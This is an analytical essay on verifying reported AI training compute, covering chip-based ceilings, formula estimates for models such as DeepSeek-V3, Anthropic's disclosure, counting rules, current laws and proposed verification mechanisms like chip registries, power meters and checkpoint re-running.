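Outsiders can calculate a site's ceiling the way a developer calculates its own training compute, from the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the utilization. Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 can perform close to 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit ones. At 40% utilization and the 8-bit speed, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs

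100,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second,

or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If its operator reports a single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that run needs only about 15 days. During the other 75 days the chips could have served customers, trained a second model or stood idle. The run could also have been six times as large as reported. From outside, all of these look much the same.

For the discrepancy test, outsiders have only a range from zero to the ceiling instead of an observed figure, and no low report can fall outside it. The ceiling is also uncertain. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, report that language model training typically achieves a utilization of 20% to 60%. Outsiders also may not know which number format the developer used. For 100,000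 H100-equivalents over 90 days, the possibilities are:

| Utilization | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 60% | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

A report of 10²⁶ FLOP is below every figure in the table.

A much smaller site could also do a run of this size. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly where Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to start missing data centers, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 146 days at the 8-bit speed. That is feasible, though slower than the two to four months developers usually take to train leading models. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 15 days. Newer chips would shorten the run. At the efficiency projected for Google's fifth Omaha building, a 10 MW site could hold about 51,000 H100-equivalents and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

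For the largest developers, the ceiling is too high to constrain much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had access to at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the same speed and utilization, a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 35 hours and 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. These chips are spread over many sites, so a single run could rarely use them all. But a developer of that size could hide a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 4% of its yearly capacity.

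### Who used the chips, and for what?

Attributing CFC-11 emissions meant finding where the gas came from, but outsiders could know exactly where AI chips are and still not know whose model the chips trained, or whether they trained one at all.

xAI, for example, built Colossus 1 in Memphis for its own models, but in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2. An analyst who kept assigning the site to xAI would have overestimated xAI's capacity and underestimated Anthropic's, and satellite images would not have revealed the mistake. Anthropic also rents much of its computing from Amazon, including about 500,000 H100-equivalents at a campus in Indiana.

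Companies that own their chips also divide them among different uses. Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets slightly under half of the total, but calls its estimates for the labs tentative. Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, so an error of ten percentage points in DeepMind's share would be about 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under four days.

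Public estimates don't go much further than a total for each developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five developers, but each figure combines research, training and inference (running finished models for users or the company itself). Financial reports allow a rough split. Using press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and other research computing and $2.7 billion for inference. It worked out the inference figure from a reported profit margin, so neither number is a measurement.

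Spending also gives only an upper limit on training compute. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent (an assumed price), $4.1 billion buys 1.6 billion chip-hours, enough for more than 20 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP even at 16-bit precision. Developers also spend this money on experiments and failed runs, so the total does not show how large any one run was.

Methane researchers could subtract published estimates for cattle and landfills from their measurements. To estimate training compute, outsiders would have to subtract the chips that serve users, but the best figures for those come from the developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing, which is more than most outsiders have had but is also self-reported.

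*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the records needed to divide a company's computing properly by purpose. The company would log each job's chip-hours, chip type, time and user, along with the code and data for research jobs or the model for inference jobs. Someone would then have to sort the jobs into categories. In the paper's invented example, 64% of computing goes to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers. An auditor could check such a division only with the company's cooperation.

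Instruments on the chips would not always reveal a false figure either. Erben and colleagues report that current tools cannot measure how much each program uses a chip when several programs share it. A developer could avoid this problem by reserving some chips for training, but outsiders would have to trust that it had done so.

### Estimating from the model instead of the chips

Outsiders can also try to work out training compute from the model itself. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses each active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training then requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much. Each token therefore costs about 6 FLOP per active parameter. With N active parameters and D training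 tokens, training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The formula is accurate when both inputs are right. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation that includes the extra work on long texts. Meta published the model's size and the amount of training data, but developers of the leading closed models usually publish neither.

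DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how far an outsider can get when a developer discloses a lot. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the network for each token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, 37 billion parameters are active at a time, and the company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. So

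C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek also reported using 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. These are export versions of the H100 with slower connections between chips but about the same peak speed. Running at the 8-bit peak for the whole time, they would have performed

2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ = 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

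The 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the formula is 17% of that, or about 35% of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the computation in 8-bit numbers and some in more precise formats, so a result in this range is plausible. The reported hours also come to about 54 days on 2,048 chips, a normal length for a training run.

However, this agreement is weak evidence that the figures are true. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens, the same chip-hours would imply a utilization of about 35% at the 8-bit peak, which would also look reasonable. A developer that wanted to understate its compute could report half the tokens it used and publish the chip-hours those tokens would take at a believable utilization. Comparing the two calculations would catch careless errors and inconsistent lies, but not false figures chosen to agree with each other.

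Outsiders can count the model's parameters and see how many are active, because DeepSeek published the weights, which are the parameters' values. The finished model doesn't record how many tokens it was trained on, so outsiders can't check that number. The estimates from the formula and from the chip-hours therefore both still depend on figures that DeepSeek reported. Nothing here suggests that those figures are false, but false ones could have looked just as plausible.

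### What happened when Anthropic disclosed its own figure?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same points on social media that day. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that labs usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons and that publishing them has a drawback.

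Anthropic had corrected outsiders before. In early 2025, it told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). The new statement covered many more models, so it was a broader test of outside estimates.

One of those estimates came from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. His assumptions were 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them:

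6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (120 × 650 × 10⁹) = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Nesov had not observed either number. He based his estimates partly on Anthropic's profit margins from serving its models and on an assumption about how efficiently its chips run. Replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, after the disclosure, he assumed lower efficiency and suggested about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each:

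6 × (450 × 10⁹) × (60 × 450 × 10⁹) = 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The estimate fell by a factor of four. The model's size accounts for a factor of about two, because it enters the calculation twice, once as the number of parameters and once through the number of tokens. A model 44% larger needs about twice the compute if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same.

Several combinations of model size, training data and chip efficiency fit what outsiders know about Anthropic's finances, so the evidence does not determine one answer. An inversion with too few wind directions has the same problem. Estimators who share an assumption will also tend to be wrong in the same direction, which may be why Kaplan found the public estimates typically too high.

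If outside estimates are this uncertain, they can't show many reports to be false. Suppose one standard deviation is a factor of three, which seems reasonable for a closed model. At k = 2, a report would fail only if it differed from the estimate by at least a factor of nine. A developer could report 10²⁶ FLOP and pass even if the outside estimate were 8 × 10²⁶.

The only evidence that the estimates were wrong is Anthropic's own statement. Nesov's revision was sensible, since the company knows its training runs far better than he does. But once an outsider adjusts an estimate to fit a company's report, that estimate is no longer an independent check on the report. Montzka and colleagues were in a much stronger position with CFC-11, because the flasks of air contained too much of the gas whatever governments had declared.

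Outsiders can't check the new figure either. It is far below what Anthropic's chips could have done in a year, so counting the chips can't show that it is false. It also applies only to "most" models, and Nesov points out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Even proof that Anthropic had trained one of them with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would not disprove the statement.

Outsiders cannot tell from test scores whether a developer has found a better algorithm or understated its compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. These might well include Claude models at the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan explains their performance by saying that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

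Scores can be a poor guide to training compute. In an earlier case, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI, in an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, estimates that the extra training behind this jump probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. The estimate depends on o1 having been built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Anyone inferring training compute from the scores would probably have guessed far too high.

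Anthropic's incentives are mixed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, so a developer has a reason to report less compute. But since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, which McCandlish said might affect it more than most other developers, so it is less likely to be understating its compute to avoid regulation. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a low figure supports that claim. No outside measurement confirms the figure, though there is no public sign that it is false.

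### What counts as training compute?

Before calling a report false, an outsider has to know which operations the developer was supposed to count. Citing a clarification from McCandlish, backslashN says Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks and receiving scores. Other developers may count differently.

Reinforcement learning and other work after the main run used to account for only about 1% of total training compute, but that share has grown. For DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, it was about 20%, according to Erben and colleagues. Epoch AI found that compute for this kind of reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If that pace continued, reasoning training would soon make up most of the total.

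Reinforcement learning also makes the 6 × N × D formula less useful. During this stage, the model generates many answers, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and then learns from some or all of them. Even an outsider who knew the size of the original training text would not know how many answers the model had generated.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, is more disputed. The EU's AI Act counts it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this but recommend leaving it out, partly because the same data can help train any number of models and an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote the data. President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, did not count it, and Epoch AI excludes it from its estimates. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute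 as pretraining.

Developers abandon many training runs. Erben and colleagues would not count these runs because the runs do not shape the final model's parameters, and DeepSeek's reported chip-hours leave out earlier research and experiments. The 6 × N × D formula also leaves out calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

A hypothetical project shows how much these choices matter. Its developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining. The synthetic data matches phi-4's share, the repeated operations match the 50% excess described earlier, and the other amounts are assumptions.

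| 10²⁵ FLOP | Pretraining and reinforcement learning only | With synthetic data | Everything the chips did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Generating synthetic data | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Repeated operations | – | – | 3 |
| Discarded runs | – | – | 4 |
| **Total** | **8** | **9.5** | **16.5** |

The developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a perfect meter on its chips would show 1.65 × 10²⁶. These figures fall on opposite sides of a 10²⁶ threshold. An outsider who compared them without knowing the counting rule might wrongly accuse the developer of hiding half of its compute.

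Combining models can make the difference larger still. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and merges them into one mixture of experts. The total could be 10²⁶ FLOP if the rules add up all ten runs, or 10²⁵ if they count only the largest. Erben and colleagues prefer counting only the largest because it is simpler, though they warn that developers could use this rule to hide compute. They know of no evidence that this would become common.

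Developers can also train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Epoch AI notes that current policies typically count only the student's training, although much of what it learns depends on the teacher. A low figure for the student could be accurate but a poor measure of the compute its abilities required.

A strict definition would remove some of this ambiguity. CFC-11 was easier to measure because a tonne of the gas counted the same whatever the factory made it for, although states still had to agree on which uses were legal. Whether an operation counts as training compute often depends on its purpose, which an observer outside the building cannot see.

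### Which false figures could outsiders catch?

Outside checks work best against claims that are physically impossible. Suppose a developer says it trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at its only site, and analysts estimate that the site holds 100,000 H100-equivalents. Using 8-bit numbers at 100% utilization, those chips could have performed at most 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. If the site's capacity were 1.7 times the estimate (two standard deviations of the uncertainty about its power), the maximum would still be 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The developer must have exaggerated, used another site or had much faster chips than the analysts thought.

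Developers sometimes have reasons to exaggerate. A start-up might want to impress investors, and a state negotiating a cap based on past use might want a high starting point. A ceiling on the compute a developer could have used is also useful when the developer names its hardware. If it claimed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 2,048 H800s in 60 days, anyone could calculate that the chips would have needed to run at nearly five times their peak speed.

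Outsiders could also refute a company's claim that it owns few chips. If a company declared 10,000 H100s at a site with 100 MW of IT power, the site would have enough electricity for about 69,000, or about 40,000 after allowing for the same factor of 1.7. The gap would be a strong reason to doubt the declaration, though the company could reply that the building was half empty or full of older, less efficient chips. Signs that all the cooling equipment was running would weaken the claim that the building was half empty.

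Such a check can expose a hidden stock of chips, but it cannot show how large any training run was. A regulator would need records from the developer or its cloud provider to determine that. Counting only the chips a company owns can also miss most of the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so either could truthfully report owning few chips while having access to a million or more.

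## Who could run a lasting, independent watch on computing?

No institution watches AI computing the way NOAA and AGAGE watch the atmosphere. The nearest equivalent is a database of data centers that the nonprofit Epoch AI began building in 2025, according to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. The database now covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. If the world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents, the database misses about 11 million, with a 90% interval of 4 to 14 million.

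The missing sites probably differ from the ones in the database, because analysts prioritize the largest data centers, concentrate on the United States and mostly leave out data centers that opened before 2024. We therefore can't safely assume that the rest of the world's chips are in similar buildings.

### Who pays, and what could disappear?

Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and about 96% of the stated total came from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. It gave $2.74 million for the data center database in March 2026 and $22.7 million in general support in October. The database therefore doesn't depend on a legislature for money, but nobody would have to replace that funding if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities.

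Epoch AI is less independent of the companies it watches. It has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, mostly on benchmarks and model evaluations, and it invests part of its funds in AI and chip stocks. It discloses all this and says it considers editorial independence when choosing partners. Nothing suggests that these ties have affected its data center estimates. But Epoch AI could lose income if it accused a client of lying, so a regulator would be unwise to rely on it alone.

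The estimates also depend on evidence that other people control:

| Source | What analysts learn from it | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Free images from Sentinel-2 satellites | When land is cleared and buildings go up | The EU, which runs the program |
| Bought images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus | The number and type of cooling units | The companies, or governments that put pressure on them |
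| Permits | Generators, turbines and building plans | Local governments and legislatures |
| Company statements | Power capacity and chips | The companies |

The free images are too coarse for counting fans, which takes a resolution of about 30 centimeters. Analysts have to buy images that sharp, and in 2026 the US government showed that it could interrupt the supply. *Satellite firm Planet Labs indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reported that Planet Labs, a Californian company, would stop providing images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone. The company said it was complying with a request the government had made to every satellite image provider. According to Free Press Journal's *Eyes in the Sky Go Dark*, Vantor, another provider, said it had received no such request, but it had also limited who could order images of areas where US forces and their allies were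 active. In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet Labs had lifted its restrictions after nearly four months.

Journalists had been using such images to check official accounts of the war. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* reports that several outlets showed the United States had probably carried out a strike that killed 175 people at an elementary school. The Pentagon initially disputed this. Much of the imagery in the early war coverage came from Planet Labs. The government may have had good military reasons for its request, but the request cut off evidence that had been contradicting official accounts.

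A four-month gap would do less harm to a record of construction than to evidence that a site was running. Buying from suppliers in several countries also helps, because a request from Washington would carry less weight with a European company such as Airbus.

Epoch AI's record is much shorter than NOAA's, which went back 36 years when CFC-11 emissions began to rise. A short record matters less for buildings, because Epoch AI's analysts can buy old satellite images and work out when a building went up, much as CSIRO's scientists can reanalyze stored air. But the analysts can't recover how heavily the chips were used. They also have no second network to compare results with, so they had to catch their own fourfold error at Microsoft's Wisconsin site.

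### Which laws create a figure to check?

Under Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, the technical documentation for a general-purpose model must include the amount of computing used to train it, for example in FLOP, and how long training took. Developers must give this to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. Developers whose models reach 10²⁵ FLOP must also notify the European Commission within two weeks. Open-source developers don't have to keep the documentation unless their model counts as a systemic risk, which the act presumes of any model above that threshold.

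If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, but the provision does not mention inspecting data centers. Officials must protect trade secrets, so outside researchers are unlikely to see the compute figure. The EU can therefore obtain a report but has little independent evidence to check it against, and Epoch AI, which has some of that evidence, does not have the report.

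California and New York use training compute to determine which AI developers and models their laws cover. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but they don't have to disclose how much compute they used for training. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, works in much the same way.

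Developers in these states therefore decide for themselves whether a model has crossed the threshold. A developer that wrongly decides its model hasn't may file nothing, which leaves no false figure for anyone to find. By contrast, under the Montreal Protocol, even a country that made no CFCs must answer "no" on a questionnaire.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor inside the company would be well placed to check training records, but the law does not appear to require a compute figure either.

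| Law | Role of training compute | Who receives a figure | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers must document it; 10²⁵ FLOP triggers extra duties | AI Office and national authorities | AI Office and experts it appoints |
| California SB 53 | Decides who is covered | Nobody | State attorney general, without a required audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Decides who is covered | Nobody | State officials, without a required audit |
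| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently decides who is covered | Apparently nobody | Independent auditors from 2028 |

### What could a verifier check with the developer's cooperation?

Two reports describe such checks in detail: *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Both mainly cover how rival governments, such as the United States and China, could check each other's compliance with a treaty, and both assume that a cheating government would spend heavily to avoid detection.

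Most of their schemes start with a registry of who owns each AI chip and where it is. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could set one up in less than a year. Inspectors would then visit data centers and look for a random sample of the registered chips. Suppose an operator has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 5% of them elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 59 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

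1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 95%.

This does not reveal chips that nobody registered. To find those, a verifier would have to track chips from the factory. That is practical for new chips because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. But millions of older chips are already in use, and no authority has tracked them.

Utility records could show whether a known site was running. If a company claims that its 100 MW data center stood half empty all year, an electricity bill showing an average of 90 MW would contradict the claim. Bills are also one of the few lasting traces of past computing. But they do not show what the chips were doing, and a company with its own gas turbines can generate power that no utility records. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips because electricity has many other uses.

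Meters on individual servers would show when each one was active. They might also help distinguish training from serving users, since the two can draw power in different patterns. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could disguise training, for instance by running it 20% slower. They suggest letting an inspector read the code once while measuring the chips' power, then watching for departures from that pattern. Network taps, which record samples of the data passing between servers, would give more detail. However, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips to capture all the traffic between them.

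A verifier could also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognize them. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger data flows of an ordinary training run. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. But the limits might interfere with lawful work on images and video, and new training methods might get around them.

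None of this confirms the size of a declared training run. To check that, a verifier can repeat parts of the run. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The verifier picks a checkpoint at random, repeats the declared training up to the next one, and compares the result with the saved copy. If 10% of the segments between checkpoints are false, checking 30 random segments gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false one.

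This could expose a developer that reported half the training tokens it had used, because the declared data would not turn one checkpoint into the next. The developer could instead try to join records from different runs, so that only the few segments at the joins would fail the check. Random samples would probably miss those, so the verifier would need tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. Another defense is to require the developer to put its training data in a random order that the verifier can confirm. That doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains, so the method is weakest for a kind of training that has been growing quickly.

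| Check | What it replaces from the CFC-11 and methane cases | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | A global total, and known places to measure | Serial numbers, locations and access for inspectors |
| Utility records | A trace that lasts | Electricity bills, or consent for the utility to share them |
| Power meters and network taps | A way to separate training from other uses | Space for devices on its servers, and keys to any encrypted traffic |
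| Re-running samples | A link between the evidence and the reported figure | Checkpoints, data and code |
| Compute accounting | A measured total to compare with the report | A log of everything the chips did |

All of these checks require permission from the developer or its government, whereas the scientists at Gosan could measure China's emissions without China's permission. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as nuclear inspectors can. But that works only if a law or treaty requires the developer to cooperate.

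### How compute accounting works

Compute accounting means checking that verified work accounts for all of the chips' activity. The verifier measures how long the chips were active, subtracts the time that the verified work would have needed, and calculates the largest training run that could fit in the remaining time.

Suppose meters at a site with 10,000 H100s show 20 million active chip-hours over 90 days, out of a possible 21.6 million. The verifier has confirmed that serving users and running experiments took 10 million. The developer also reports a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and re-running samples supports the report. In one of Baker and colleagues' methods, the time accounted for by a training run is

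chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization).

At its 8-bit peak speed, an H100 performs about 7.13 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 50% utilization, the run needs

3 × 10²⁵ / (7.13 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) = 8.4 million chip-hours.

That leaves 1.6 million active chip-hours unexplained, enough for a hidden run of about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The answer depends heavily on the assumed utilization:

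| Assumed utilization | Training run, million chip-hours | All verified work, million chip-hours | Unexplained, million chip-hours | Largest hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.5 | 20.5 | None | None |
| 50% | 8.4 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 60% | 7.0 | 17.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If the verifier assumes too low a utilization, it will overestimate the chip time a run needed, and the developer can secretly use the difference. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a high utilization. But if an honest developer used 10 million chip-hours at 42% utilization, a verifier who assumed 50% would be unable to account for 1.6 million of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could reduce false alarms by estimating the best realistic utilization for each kind of work, or by helping developers reach it.

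Accounting for compute gets harder as companies acquire more chips. A developer with a million H100-equivalents can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year at 40% utilization. If 8% of its computing went unexplained, as in the middle row of the table, the unexplained part could include a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier would have to account for 99.6% of the total. Checking each site separately would help, since a large run usually needs many connected chips at once. But Scher and Thiergart expect developers to get better at training one model across several sites.

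### Is it feasible?

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements soon if they wanted to badly enough, even though most of the technology they describe needs years of development. They reason that inspectors with enough access can often do without that technology, because they can already count chips, install cameras and check cables. Baker and colleagues are also fairly optimistic, because they found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. However, engineers have yet to build many of those answers or test them against a determined cheat.

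Trade secrecy is the most serious objection. Re-running a training segment requires the developer's code, data and model weights, which could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Baker and colleagues propose re-running the segment on a cluster that the verifier operates, inside a building whose exits the developer controls. Only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the building. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

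In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues instead propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small processor that records the chip's work. Together, these processors could certify that a developer used less than a given number of FLOP to train a model, without revealing the exact figure. Opening a case would erase the secret key that makes that processor's certificates valid. This would solve much of the secrecy problem, but it is still a proposal, and the team expects early versions may have to compromise on security.

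The cost varies widely with the method. Baker and colleagues roughly estimate that storing the data needed to check a model's answers would add about 0.01% to the cost of running the model. Precise power measurements could require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. Replacing 4 million H100s that had inadequate security would cost about $120 billion. Research spending has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for hardware like Petrie's.

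A regulator checking a company in its own country would have an easier job than either report assumes. If it trusts the chipmaker, it can use the performance counters already built into the chips instead of installing new sensors. When a developer rents its computing, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, the cloud provider also has its own record of the chip-hours it sold. That record resembles the export data that help to check imports under the Montreal Protocol. It would be less useful for checking Google, which trains on its own chips.

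Employees are another source of information that regulators could use immediately. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest showing staff the relevant parts of their employer's declaration and asking them privately whether it is accurate. But a company could limit a hidden run to a small, loyal team, and such runs will need fewer people as AI systems do more of the work.

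### Who would appoint and pay the verifier?

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace an auditor that asks difficult questions. A government agency avoids that problem, but foreign companies may suspect it of spying. Baker and colleagues think states would more readily trust an international body not to steal secrets, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a large state's intelligence services. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national governments. One compromise would be a national office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

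A registry could also help pay for the work. A fee of $1 a year for each of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would raise $20 million, about seven times the grant for Epoch AI's database. At that price, an owner would save almost nothing by leaving chips off the registry. No single developer or donor could cut off the verifier's income, although the governments that set the fee could abolish it.

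The verifier would also need the right to publish its results. If it could announce only "pass" or "fail", developers could keep their secrets, but outsiders would have to trust its judgment. Without revealing any code, it could also publish, for example, the share of chip-hours it had accounted for at each company and the utilization it had assumed. Other researchers could then repeat the arithmetic, although they would still have to trust the verifier's measurements.
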